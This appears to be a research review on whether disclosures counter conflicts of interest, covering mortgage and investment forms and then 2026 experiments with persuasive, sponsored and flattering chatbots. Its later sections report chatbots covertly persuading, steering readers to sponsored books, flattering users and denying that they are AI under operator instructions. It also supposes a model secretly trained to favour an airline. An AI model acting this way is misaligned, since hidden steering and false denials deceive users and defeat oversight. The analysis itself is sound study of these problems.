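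The researchers had shortened the sheets so that people would see the disclosure, and every sheet gave the total, so reading was not the problem. The total already took the payment into account, so borrowers didn't have to judge whether an adviser was honest. They had no reason to think less of the broker's loan because of the payment, and a borrower who rejected it for that reason would have lost $300.

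Most people did not understand the payment either. When interviewers asked what the disclosure meant, only 25% (76 people) explained it correctly. Of those 76, just 55% got both cost comparisons right, compared with 88% of people in the control groups. Lacko and Pappalardo acknowledge that some of the 76 may only have paraphrased the sheet. Even among people in the disclosure groups who felt very certain which loan was cheaper, only 73% were right.

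The layout probably caused much of the confusion. HUD's format added the lender's payment to the broker's charge and then subtracted it, so the broker's sheet showed a charge of $4,300 while the other sheet showed $1,500. People who picked the wrong loan usually said that it, or some part of it, cost less, and few mentioned the payment. Lacko and Pappalardo tentatively suspect that the larger charge caused the confusion, and think borrowers would most likely ignore a payment listed on its own line. Their experiment is strong evidence against mixing a payment into a list of prices, but weaker evidence against disclosing it in a plain sentence.

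Larkfare could make HUD's mistake by printing "Commission: $30" under a $540 fare from an airline that pays it. Some travellers would add the $30 to the fare, or prefer a website that charged $560 and mentioned no commission. A law that required only chatbots to disclose commissions would encourage this error, because ordinary booking sites take commissions too. For mortgages, Lacko and Pappalardo prefer clear disclosure of costs and a reminder to compare offers. They suggest that if regulators want to mention payments, every loan should carry the same general statement that brokers and direct lenders alike may earn more when the borrower pays more.

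### Four attempts to explain a broker's incentive

In 2008, the Federal Reserve proposed a rule that would let a lender pay a mortgage broker only if the broker had first told the customer three things: the broker's total fee, that the customer would bear all of it even if the lender paid it, and that a payment from the lender could influence the broker to offer a worse loan. Macro International's *Consumer Testing of Mortgage Broker Disclosures* (2008) describes 35 interviews with people who had recently taken out or refinanced a mortgage. They thought aloud while reading a broker's agreement, then answered questions about it. There were four rounds of interviews, and the researchers revised the agreement between rounds.

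Everyone in the first round could state the broker's fee. Yet after four rounds, most readers still did not understand why a lender's payment gave the broker a reason to arrange a higher interest rate. Many had assumed that a broker would work in their best interest. Some thought the lender set the rate from the borrower's credit record alone, so they could not see how the broker could raise it. Others found the agreement contradictory, because it gave a fixed fee and then explained that the broker earned more on loans with higher rates. A commission might similarly puzzle a traveller who assumes that Larkfare's assistant just looks up the cheapest flight. To understand why the commission matters, she would first need to learn that the assistant has some choice over what it recommends.

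Readers in the first round had not realised that their best protection was to compare several brokers and lenders. Later versions told them so directly, which worked better. Another revision explained that lenders' own staff had the same conflict of interest as brokers, but some readers still expected to pay less commission by going straight to a lender. This suggests that HUD's confusing layout was not the only source of the bias in the FTC's experiment. A few readers also disliked a broker who discussed the fee in such detail before doing any work for them.

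The Federal Reserve dropped the proposed disclosure that July. In 2010 it instead prohibited lenders from basing a broker's pay on the loan's interest rate, which removed the incentive that readers had struggled to understand.

### Mortgage forms that state the costs

Redesigning disclosures helped far more when they described costs. In *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, Lacko and Pappalardo (2007) gave 819 recent mortgage customers either the existing federal forms or a three-page prototype, and asked them about two imaginary loans. People with the prototype answered 80% of the questions correctly, compared with 61% for people with the existing forms. If anything, this understates the prototype's advantage, because the researchers used a version of the existing forms with more information than the law required.

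| What the borrower had to identify | Correct with existing forms | Correct with prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Total up-front charges | 13% | 78% |
| That the loan included optional insurance | 26% | 70% |
| That refinancing within two years would incur a penalty | 32% | 56% |
| Which of two loans was cheaper | 63% | 76% |
| Why two kinds of interest rate differ | 21% | 41% |
| That a large final payment was due | 70% | 70% |

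The first page of the prototype summarised all the key costs, and the other two pages gave details. Lacko and Pappalardo left out figures that confused people and added ones that borrowers needed, such as the total up-front charges. Readers' understanding of that total improved the most, because they no longer had to work it out. It improved less where they had to understand a mechanism. Similarly, participants in medical trials understood their right to leave better than they understood random assignment. The result for the final payment is harder to explain, because 30% of readers still missed it even though the prototype highlighted it.

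The tests took place in a quiet room, without a deadline or other paperwork. In 36 separate interviews, the researchers compared what recent borrowers believed about their loans with their loan documents. Many borrowers had loans that cost significantly more than they thought, and some seemed to discover this during the interview. Several had relied on a loan officer or broker to explain the terms.

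The prototype listed what borrowers would pay but not what anyone else would earn. Its success therefore supports showing the traveller that another nonstop costs $60 less, but does not show that a better-written disclosure could make her understand why the assistant recommended the more expensive flight.

### What investors made of Form CRS

American investors can get advice from a broker, who usually earns a commission on each trade, or from an investment adviser, who usually charges a percentage of the client's savings. The two have different legal duties, and many investors do not know which kind they have hired. In April 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates both, proposed a short summary for firms to give their clients. Every firm that serves retail investors must now provide one, according to the SEC's *Form CRS Relationship Summary; Amendments to Form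 ADV*.

Kleimann Communication Group's *Final Report on Testing of Proposed Customer Relationship Summary Disclosures* (2018) reproduces the draft form for firms that offer both brokerage and advisory services. The form contained most of what a loyalty disclosure would. Investors read that some companies pay the firm to offer their products, that the firm offers a limited selection of investments, and that other firms might have cheaper ones. They also read that a broker must act in their best interest when recommending an investment, and that the firm's interests can conflict with theirs. The form ended with questions for investors to ask the firm, including whether anyone else pays it in connection with their investments.

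The SEC hired the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, to test the draft. RAND sent an online survey to 1,816 people and, according to the Investment Adviser Association (2018), conducted 31 interviews. Nearly 90% of survey respondents thought the form would help them decide (InvestmentNews, *SEC tests show investors don't understand disclosure form for brokers, advisers*, 2018), though more than half found it too long (ThinkAdvisor, *SEC Releases Investor Testing Report on Form CRS*, 2018). But the survey asked people how well they thought they understood the form without testing whether they did, and people with a poor grasp of a consent form had also felt well informed.

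The interviews were less encouraging. The Consumer Federation of America (2018), an association of consumer groups, quotes them at length in a letter to the SEC.

| Part of a loyalty disclosure | What the draft told investors | How some interviewees reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Who else pays | Some companies pay the firm to offer their investments | They took the admission as a sign of honesty |
| Whose interests come first | The firm has duties to you, but its interests can conflict with yours | They thought the two statements contradicted each other |
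| Limits | A broker need not monitor your account unless you both agree to it | They were unsure how anyone would monitor an account |

Many interviewees did not know what "fiduciary" meant, although the form used this word for the adviser's stricter duty. One person liked the advisory account because it seemed to promise that the adviser would eliminate conflicts of interest, but the draft let the adviser disclose a conflict instead of eliminating it. Another seemed to understand the section on fees, which explained that brokers earn more when clients trade more, but at the end of the interview thought the adviser had more reason than the broker to encourage frequent trading.

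Some people who complained of a contradiction had understood the form. One interviewee concluded that the firm was "doing things so that we get paid", which is a fair summary of a conflict of interest. The form began by stating a reassuring duty and qualified it later, so a careful reader was right to wonder which statement to believe. Larkfare's first layer avoids this problem by starting with the payments and making no general promise to put travellers first.

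The Consumer Federation of America, which opposed the SEC's plan and wanted stricter duties for brokers, chose which passages of RAND's report to quote. Its letter therefore shows that these misunderstandings occurred, but not how common they were. Kleimann Communication Group's own study, done for the Federation and two other critics of the proposal, consisted of 90-minute interviews with only 16 people. Nearly all of them noticed that brokers charge by the transaction and advisers by the size of the account. They were much less sure whether brokers and advisers offered the same advice and monitoring.

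RAND's test also did not compare firms that have more conflicts of interest with firms that have fewer, which is the most important comparison for learning whether investors discount advice accurately. The draft disclosure listed much the same conflicts for both kinds of account, so the test could not show whether investors would trust a firm less if it had more of them. The Consumer Federation of America suggests comparing a typical broker with an adviser who takes no payments from third parties.

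In the SEC's *Investor Testing of the Proposed Relationship Summary for Investment Advisers and Broker-Dealers* (2018), its chairman, Jay Clayton, took RAND's results as support for a clear and concise summary. The final form came into use in June 2020. Within a month, SEC staff had found problems with the form and content of some firms' versions (InvestmentNews, *SEC cites deficiencies in Form CRS filings*). In December 2021 the staff described many as full of jargon (BenefitsPRO, 2021). The Institute for the Fiduciary Standard, an advocacy group, also studied forms that firms were giving to customers and concluded that they made the difference between brokers and advisers less clear (InvestmentNews, *Fiduciary advocates call on SEC to fix Form CRS*, 2021). These reviews judged the quality of the documents but did not measure what clients learned from them.

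### Payday loans, investment funds and credit cards

Interviews and quizzes cannot show what people will do with their money. Bertrand and Morse's *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing* (2011) describes a field trial at a national chain of payday lenders, which make small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday. Borrowers received their cash in envelopes printed with information. One version added up the fees on a $300 loan, which came to $45 for two weeks and $270 if the borrower kept renewing it for three months, compared with $15 for three months on a credit card. Information of this kind reduced borrowing by about a tenth over the next four months, and adding up the fees in dollars reduced it more than comparing annual interest rates did.

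In *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?*, also from 2011, however, Beshears, Choi and colleagues found that shorter documents made no detectable difference to people's choices. University staff chose investment funds using either full legal prospectuses or short summaries, and their pay depended on how the funds performed. Some funds deducted a sales charge, which typically pays the broker who sells the fund. Even people who would hold their funds for only a month did not avoid these charges, though they had almost no chance of earning the money back in that time.

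Disclosures to credit card customers have had little effect either. *Are Information Disclosures Effective?* (Seira, Elizondo and Laguna-Müggenburg, 2017) reports a large randomised trial among indebted cardholders in Mexico. Displaying the interest rate prominently had no effect, while warnings and comparisons with other borrowers had modest effects at best. In the United States, statements must show the monthly payment that would clear the balance in three years. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) finds that slightly more people paid that amount after the rule took effect, but that payments did not rise overall. It estimates that limits on fees in the same law saved cardholders $11.9 billion a year.

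A payday borrower who sees that she will pay $270 in fees on a $300 loan can tell at once that the fees nearly equal the loan. To learn this from an annual interest rate, she would have to convert the rate to a loan of a few weeks and then account for renewals. A fund's sales charge requires a similar calculation. The dollar figure on an American credit card statement requires no calculation, yet it had little effect, perhaps because many people who carry a balance have no spare money to pay it off faster. A concrete figure seems to help most when the reader has an affordable alternative.

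The payday borrowers received the envelope after taking out a loan, so they could use the information only when deciding whether to borrow again, and only if they remembered it or kept the envelope. A traveller may book only one trip a year, so a notice that arrives with her ticket would probably help her little.

These trials suggest that "This flight costs $60 more than another nonstop" would inform users better than "Airlines pay us for some recommendations". The price comparison would help a traveller even if she had never thought about the assistant's loyalties. But it compares only price, and only with a flight that the assistant chose. If the assistant steered her towards a worse connection at the same fare, she would still need to know about the airlines' payments.

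### Whether disclosure works through firms and other readers

Defenders of disclosure reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider that it can work even if most customers do not read it. A company that must publish its commissions may reduce them to avoid embarrassment. Journalists and regulators can read the disclosure for everyone else, and rivals can advertise that they do better. A few careful shoppers might keep a seller honest if it cannot tell them apart from the rest, but the one or two in 1,000 who opened a software licence in Bakos and colleagues' study are probably too few.

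The evidence from restaurants in Los Angeles County, for years the best known in support of this reply, is weaker than it first appeared. The restaurants had to display hygiene grades in their windows from 1998, and Jin and Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores had risen and hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by 20%. But in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader point out that a huge salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before grading began, so illness was bound to fall afterwards even without grades. They found the same apparent improvement in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. The restaurants may still have become cleaner, but higher scores alone are weak evidence of this, since inspectors may have become more lenient once a low grade could drive customers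 away.

Form CRS better supports one part of the argument. SEC staff and an advocacy group read the forms, found faults that few clients would have noticed, and pressed for changes. However, they asked for clearer documents, and a firm could satisfy them by describing its conflicts of interest in simpler language without removing any. The evidence on doctors is also mixed, since publicity seems to have discouraged small payments from drug companies but not large ones.

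Rivals may encourage customers to misread a disclosure. Lacko and Pappalardo warn that direct lenders could do this by drawing borrowers' attention to a broker's payment. A booking site that took larger commissions than Larkfare, but did not have to disclose them, could do the same with Larkfare's disclosure.

The Federal Reserve's ban on rate-based payments is the clearest case in which brokers' incentives changed. The regulator already knew how lenders paid brokers, and learned from interviews that borrowers could not protect themselves. The ban did not come about because customers or journalists had read a disclosure. Regulators know much less about what operators have told their chatbots to recommend. A public list of Larkfare's payers and commission rates would help them find out, even if no traveller opened it. But outside readers will probably focus on the largest companies, and a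 small booking site could publish such a list for years before anyone checked it.

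## Experiments with chatbots that carry a disclosure

Unlike a mortgage form, a chatbot keeps talking after its user has read the disclosure, and it may still persuade her. Three large experiments in 2026 tested whether disclosures limit this influence. Telling people that they were dealing with an AI made no measurable difference. "Sponsored" labels and warnings about flattery affected what people noticed or thought about the chatbot more than what they decided. A disclosure that quoted the chatbot's own instructions cut the chatbot's influence by about half.

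### A chatbot with instructions to change people's minds

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared an identity disclosure with an intent disclosure, which reveals what the operator has told the system to achieve and how. They recruited 1,500 British adults in late July 2026, the week before Article 50 of the EU's AI Act made identity disclosures compulsory. Each participant rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot that argued for the policy, and then rated their support again. The chatbot's system prompt instructed it to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them.

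Every group used the same chatbot. One group saw no disclosure. Before the chat, a second group saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a line saying that an AI wrote all the messages. A third group's card also had a highlighted warning, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", followed by the position the chatbot would argue for. Below this were the verbatim opening of the system prompt, a description of the chatbot's method, and a note that it had instructions to hide its aim. The card stayed on the screen for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated its main point throughout the chat.

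| | No disclosure | AI label | AI label and intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in support for the policy | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | 6.3 points |
| Remembered seeing the disclosure | 29.5%, wrongly | 97.8% | 79.1% |
| Knew they had talked to an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The AI label probably did nothing because people already knew what it told them. A study that is too small can miss a real effect, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr decided in advance to call the label ineffective only if the data ruled out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The data ruled out anything much over two points. In earlier experiments that they cite, labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, and conversations were about as persuasive whether people thought they were talking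 to an AI or a human. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) tested disclaimers attached to paragraphs of advice and found generally high trust, averaging 3.94 out of 5 over 378 ratings.

The intent disclosure reduced the chatbot's effect by 6.8 points compared with either of the other groups. This is an effect size of only 0.25, because people's views on the policies varied so widely. Of the people who saw the intent disclosure, 79.1% remembered it, though this doesn't show that they understood it. If the disclosure affected only the people who remembered it, it reduced the chatbot's effect on them by about 8.6 points.

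Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose 60 policies on which an earlier study had found chatbots especially persuasive, and tested a single persuasive prompt on a single model. Disclosure may be less or more effective against a different style of persuasion. Participants also had to exchange at least two rounds of messages before they could leave. Those who had read the intent disclosure wrote slightly more messages on average than those who had seen no disclosure (3.4 versus 3.0), but outside an experiment, some people would have closed the window as soon as they read the disclosure.

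People who read the intent disclosure also found the methods of the campaign behind the chatbot less acceptable and supported stronger penalties, by about a third of a point on seven-point scales. They felt colder towards the chatbot too, though hardly anyone was angry. The AI label did not have these effects. A campaign that can choose its disclosure therefore has good reason to use only the AI label, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest making intent disclosures binding and open to audit.

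### Persuasion knowledge

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr interpret their result using the persuasion knowledge model, which Friestad and Wright published in 1994. People learn from experience what salespeople and campaigners want and how they try to get it. When they recognise an attempt to persuade them, they can use this knowledge to look for gaps in the argument or ask what the speaker has left out. They have no reason to do this if they think the speaker is neutral. A disclosure should therefore help when it reveals an aim that people had not recognised, and add little when the aim is obvious.

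The researchers asked participants how far they agreed that the chatbot had been trying to influence them, that they had been aware of this during the chat, and that they could tell which strategies it was using. Without a disclosure, their agreement averaged about 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. The AI label did not raise this average, but people who read the intent disclosure scored 0.7 points higher than those who saw only the label, an effect size of 0.49.

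These answers are weak evidence of understanding, since someone who has just read that a chatbot will try to change her opinion may only be repeating the card when she agrees that it tried. What participants typed is stronger evidence. About twice as many wrote something like "not convinced" or "I disagree" after reading the intent disclosure, and participants also reported arguing more in their heads. But the researchers asked about this after the second rating, so they cannot establish that arguing back protected people's opinions.

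According to this model, Larkfare's travellers might learn more from an intent disclosure than these participants did. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, and even people who saw no disclosure partly recognised the attempt to persuade them. A traveller who thinks the travel assistant is impartial would probably be less suspicious. However, an experiment with shoppers found that people can learn of a chatbot's commercial aim and still largely follow its suggestions.

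### Choosing a book from a chatbot that promotes some of them

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, and others described what they wanted to a chatbot. The chatbot retrieved five relevant books at a time, one of which the software had randomly marked as sponsored. The chatbots ran on five different models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded people.

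| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Score for detecting the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed the sponsored book first but described it neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that promoted sponsored books, with no disclosure | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
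| Chatbot that promoted sponsored books without being obvious about it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so the disclosure may have helped somewhat. Salvi and colleagues tested the undisclosed version in January 2026 and the disclosed one in February, on separate groups of volunteers. They did not assign people to the two versions at random, so a difference between the groups could have hidden a modest benefit or created the appearance of one.

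The software picked the sponsored book at random, so on average that book suited readers no better than the other four. Readers who corrected fully for the sales talk would have chosen it about 20% of the time, or perhaps 27% if its place at the front of the list still swayed them. Readers who had seen the warning and labels chose it more than twice as often as that, so on average they discounted the chatbot's advice far too little.

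The detection scores are harder to interpret. Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations and, if so, towards which books. A participant's score was the percentage of the books she named that were sponsored, or zero if she had noticed no bias. A score of 35.1% seems remarkably low given that the labels stood beside the sponsored books throughout, but a participant who saw the labels might not think of open advertising as bias, and she would then have scored zero. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but didn't connect them to how the chatbot was talking. To test this, researchers could ask participants which books the chatbot had instructions to promote.

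After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. In the group with labels, about 39% kept the book. The researchers then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books and let everyone decide again. The share keeping the book fell by 5.0 percentage points in the group with labels and by 5.2 points in the group that had the same sales talk without labels. If the labels had fully informed people, the explanation should have given them less reason to change their minds. But participants also learned from the explanation that the experiment was about manipulation, which was not on the labels. Some may have given up the book out of annoyance rather than because they had learned which books were sponsored.

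### What a label on one book leaves out

The label identified the sponsored book, but the chatbots did much of their steering through how they described the other four. Salvi and colleagues classified the descriptions by persuasive tactic. In the version without a disclosure, the chatbots were 55 percentage points more likely to add caveats or warnings to unsponsored books than to sponsored ones. They were also more likely to describe unsponsored books in flat, perfunctory language, and wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book. They rarely made provably false claims.

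Participants were most likely to choose the sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot most played down the alternatives. The researchers did not control which tactics the chatbots used, so this does not prove that playing down the alternatives caused the choices. But it suggests why the labels had so little effect. A participant who discounted the praise for a labelled book would still have had little reason to want any of the others.

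If Larkfare's assistant behaved in the same way, a "Sponsored" label beside the $600 flight would make the traveller wary of praise for that flight, but not of a lukewarm sentence about the $540 one. Larkfare could add, "We say less about airlines that don't pay us", or show both flights in the same plain format.

Instructing the chatbots to avoid detection reduced their influence by 20.5 points, much more than the disclosure did. To stay unnoticed, they gave up some of their most obvious tactics, such as giving unsponsored books perfunctory descriptions. An operator that fears exposure might therefore steer less aggressively than one that has disclosed its sponsors and feels free to promote them openly. But readers using the secretive chatbots still chose the sponsored book about twice as often as chance would predict, and very few could identify which book was sponsored.

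### Warnings about flattery

A chatbot can also mislead people by agreeing with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. This bias resembles the conflict of interest that Lange found hard to isolate, because people tend to prefer a chatbot that flatters them, and its developer may gain if they come back. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to talk to a chatbot about a real personal dispute. The chatbot had instructions to treat whatever they had done as reasonable and justified.

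Participants saw either no banner or one of three. The shortest said only that the chatbot was an AI. A longer one added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The longest also warned that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being. The AI banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot's morals, with effect sizes of 0.18 and 0.16, and made them slightly less likely to want to use it again.

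The warnings had much less effect on people's judgment of the dispute. Participants' belief that they had been in the right fell slightly (effect sizes of 0.08 and 0.09), and their willingness to apologise or make amends barely changed. None of these differences was statistically significant. The confidence intervals for that belief include reductions of about 0.2, which is larger than the 0.15 that Ibrahim and colleagues had set as the smallest effect worth caring about. A modest benefit is therefore still possible, but one as large as the 0.25 that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found looks unlikely.

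Ibrahim and colleagues offer several explanations. The warnings did not reduce people's sense that the chatbot understood and cared about them, and flattery may influence people through that feeling rather than through their judgment of the chatbot's objectivity. People may also accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them. A warning may also make users feel that they understand the system, which leads them to rely on it more.

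The warning also gave people little to act on. To use a caution that the chatbot might agree with her "even when you are wrong", a user would have to consider whether she was wrong, which she had hoped the chatbot would help her decide. The banner did not disclose that this chatbot would take her side whatever she had done. If she had read its instructions, she could have concluded that its agreement was no evidence that she was right.

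### Advertisements inside the answer

Tang, Sun and colleagues, in *Ads That Talk Back*, built a chatbot that worked advertisements into its replies. It might mention Expedia when asked for a nine-day itinerary in Seoul, or link to LinkedIn when asked for the code of a personal website. They tested it on 179 people and showed some of them a disclosure about the advertising. Only 51.7% noticed it, and two people clicked on it for more information. People who used the GPT-4o version without a disclosure thought better of the advertised products than any other group did. The groups had only about 30 people each, so this comparison is much less reliable than those in the larger experiments.

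Users may not want a more visible notice. For *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 18,576 judgments from people who compared versions of the same answer with an advertisement in different places. People tended to prefer versions in which the advertisement was less visible, and when it was labelled "Sponsored", they preferred it closer to the end of the answer. A company that followed these preferences would put the labelled advertisement where fewer people would notice it. Ai and colleagues measured which version people liked, and did not test whether the label improved anyone's judgment.

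A label can also reduce trust when the advertising may have done no harm. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, describe an experiment by Qin, Lin and Zhang in which users explicitly asked for a product and then saw it with an advertising disclosure. The users trusted the AI less because it seemed less neutral. Some distrust may be sensible, since selling advertising gives the company a conflict of interest. But Ji and colleagues note that worries about commercial influence could make people rely less on an answer that advertisers had not affected. A traveller who asked Larkfare for a Corvo flight and then learned that Corvo pays commission might doubt the departure time, which the commission gives Larkfare no reason to misstate.

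### Why the results differ

If the chatbot's influence is measured as the share of sponsored choices above the 20% expected by chance, the intent disclosure removed about 54% of that influence and the book labels about 14%. The confidence intervals for these reductions correspond to roughly 35% to 73% for the intent disclosure and anything up to 37% for the labels. There is probably a real difference between the two, but it could be much smaller than estimated, and the experiments differed in several ways that could explain it.

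| Experiment | What people could learn from the fullest disclosure | What they had to decide | What they could fall back on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | This chatbot's aim, method and instructions | How strongly to support a policy | The opinion they already held |
| Salvi and colleagues | That the chatbot would promote some books, and which ones | Which book to receive | Books that the chatbot had described less warmly |
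| Ibrahim and colleagues | That the chatbot might flatter them, and that this could do harm | Whether they had behaved well in a dispute | The possibility that they had been in the wrong |

The flattery warning was vague, so its weak effect is unsurprising. The weak effect of the book labels is more puzzling, because they marked exactly which recommendations to distrust. Knowing the direction of the steering helped the traveller in the two-flight example a good deal, but that traveller also knew its strength, which readers of the labels did not. The word "Sponsored" covers both a neutral description at the front of a list and a determined sales pitch, and people chose the sponsored book 26.8% of the time in the first case and 61.2% in the second.

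Someone who reads a chatbot's actual instructions is better prepared for the conversation, because she knows that it will offer facts and expert opinions that all support one side, and she can recognise them. Reading that the chatbot was told to conceal its aim may also have had an effect. In the British survey about surgeons, people lost the most trust in the surgeon who had hidden his interest. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr put the aim, the method, the quotation and the concealment on the same card, so they cannot separate the effects. An experiment that gave each of these to a different group could test whether Larkfare would have to quote the instruction "recommend partner airlines first" or could simply explain it.

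Resisting the chatbot was also easier in some experiments than in others. To reject its case for a policy, a person only had to keep the opinion she already had. A reader had to choose a book, often from titles she had not heard of, and the sponsored one cost no more than the others. Anyone who discounted the flattering chatbot had to consider that she might have treated a friend badly. A traveller, like the reader, has to choose something, but she can compare prices on another site and has $60 to lose, so the book experiment may understate how strongly she would respond to a disclosure.

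The slider ratings may have made the intent disclosure look more effective than it was. The ratings had no consequences for participants, and people who have just read that a chatbot will try to change their minds may keep their ratings steady so as not to look gullible. Choosing a book is a stronger test, because participants believed they would receive the one they chose. Participants also gave the second rating straight after the conversation, so it is unclear whether the difference would have lasted.

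### Less persuasion is not accurate discounting

Halving a chatbot's influence is an improvement only if it had too much influence before. The chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment made 12,681 factual claims, and an automated fact-checker rated 95.7% of them accurate. Some participants must have learned true and relevant things about the policy, and ought to have changed their minds somewhat.

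The experiment included no balanced account of the policies, so it can't show whether the intent disclosure brought people's support closer to what a balanced account would have produced. People who read the disclosure moved 6.3 points. If a balanced account would have raised average support by 3 points, they were still too easily persuaded, though less so than the others. If it would have raised support by 10 points, they moved too little, and people who saw no disclosure were closer to the right amount.

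Ignoring the chatbot altogether would also be a mistake. It had instructions to lead with the most compelling evidence for one side, so a sensible listener would mostly accept its facts but assume that it had left out unfavourable ones, as the buyer does in Milgrom's model. She would then look for the other side's evidence before making up her mind. Measuring how far her opinion moved cannot show whether she reasoned this way or just stopped listening.

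The researchers would also have needed an unsteered chatbot to test for accurate discounting. It would present both sides fairly and carry an equally prominent card that truthfully describes its instructions. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise tested only a flattering chatbot, so they could not check whether the warnings made people dismiss deserved support. Salvi and colleagues included a chatbot that described every book neutrally, but did not test a labeled version of it.

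### Repeated use and disclosures by the chatbot itself

Participants in the three large experiments used the chatbot once. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect of their disclosure may weaken as users get used to it. Salvi and colleagues think repeated use could make people either trust a shopping assistant more or grow suspicious of it. Larkfare's customers may return only once or twice a year, so the notice might still seem fairly new each time. Someone who asks a general chatbot for advice every day would see the same notice hundreds of times, and a result from her first conversation is a poor guide to how she would treat it later. A trial lasting several weeks could randomly vary whether the notice appears every time or only when the chatbot has a reason to steer the answer.

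In most of these tests, the disclosure appeared on the page around the chat, and the chatbot took no part in it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept their chatbot from learning which card a participant had seen, so that it could not adapt. This makes the experiment better controlled, but an operator could let its chatbot read the notice and respond to the doubts that the notice raises.

Salvi and colleagues came closer to testing a chatbot that discloses its own interests. In the version with labels, they also instructed the chatbots to disclose a book's sponsorship whenever the chatbots mentioned the book. Sometimes the chatbots presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality or relevance instead of just disclosing it. Blog readers can make the same mistake on their own. Sah and colleagues found that a disclosure made a blogger seem more expert. Salvi and colleagues' experiment cannot isolate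 the effect of the chatbots' statements because they were combined with the labels and the warning.

Users may pay more attention to what a chatbot tells them than to a notice beside it. Only two of Tang and colleagues' participants clicked on the disclosure, but many more asked the chatbot to change the advertising, with requests such as "Remove the portion about Nike, please." Another participant asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise and reported that it said no.

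## Whether an AI system's statement about its loyalties is true

If a chatbot falsely tells a user that nobody pays it to advertise, and she believes it, she is worse off than if she had not asked. An AI system's account of its loyalties can mislead people in four ways, which differ in who, if anyone, knows the truth.

| What goes wrong | How it might happen to Larkfare's assistant | Who knows the truth |
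|---|---|---|
| The operator tells the system to conceal something | Larkfare instructs it to deny that airlines pay commission | Larkfare |
| The system leaves something out, though nobody told it to | It recommends Corvo without mentioning that Corvo pays | Larkfare |
| The system cannot report what its training made it favour | Orrin's training happened to give the model a preference for one airline | Perhaps nobody |
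| Someone trained the system to hide a loyalty | An employee at Orrin secretly trained the model to favour an airline | The employee |

### Whether a chatbot will say that it is an AI

The simplest fact a chatbot can disclose about itself is that it is an AI. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models would do so when asked. The researchers, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, wrote 20 versions of the question and 35 system prompts, and ran every combination ten times. They used another model to classify the replies and counted evasive ones as failures.

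When the prompt described an ordinary assistant, most of the models nearly always said that they were AI. For most models, the rate fell below 50% when the prompt gave them a human persona with a name and an age. When the prompt told the models not to admit to being AI, every model admitted it in fewer than 1.5% of written conversations. Even when the prompt also required disclosure whenever a user asked, the rate stayed below 25%.

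The persona result matters even for honest companies, because a persona can lead a model to make false claims without any instruction to lie. Larkfare could call its assistant Marina to make it friendlier and end up with an assistant that claims to be human. Gausen and colleagues did not ask about payments, but a persona such as "independent travel expert" might also lead a model to deny a commission.

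Gausen and colleagues tested single questions in English, on models that developers have since improved on. GPT-4o also admitted to being an AI more often in speech than in writing, so a result for one version of an assistant may not hold for another. Gausen and colleagues want developers to train models to answer truthfully when asked if they are an AI, whatever the operator's prompt contains. This is easier for identity than for loyalties. "I am an AI" is true wherever a model runs, so Orrin could train the answer once. But the list of airlines that pay Larkfare is specific to Larkfare and can change in a week, so Orrin could at most train its model not to deny what the prompt contains.

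### How often models mention a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as assistants for a flight-booking site, a job much like that of Larkfare's assistant. The system prompt included a non-binding request to favour three sponsoring airlines. A user wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the model could recommend a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one at $500 to $700. Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

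In a second experiment, the user asked to book a flight with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Wu and colleagues counted how often the model brought up a sponsored flight anyway. When it did, they checked whether it said the flight was sponsored and whether it described that flight more favourably than the one the user wanted. The figures below average their results across richer and poorer users and different amounts of reasoning.

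| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight (first experiment) | Did not say the flight was sponsored (second experiment) | Described it more favourably (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | 19% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 36% |
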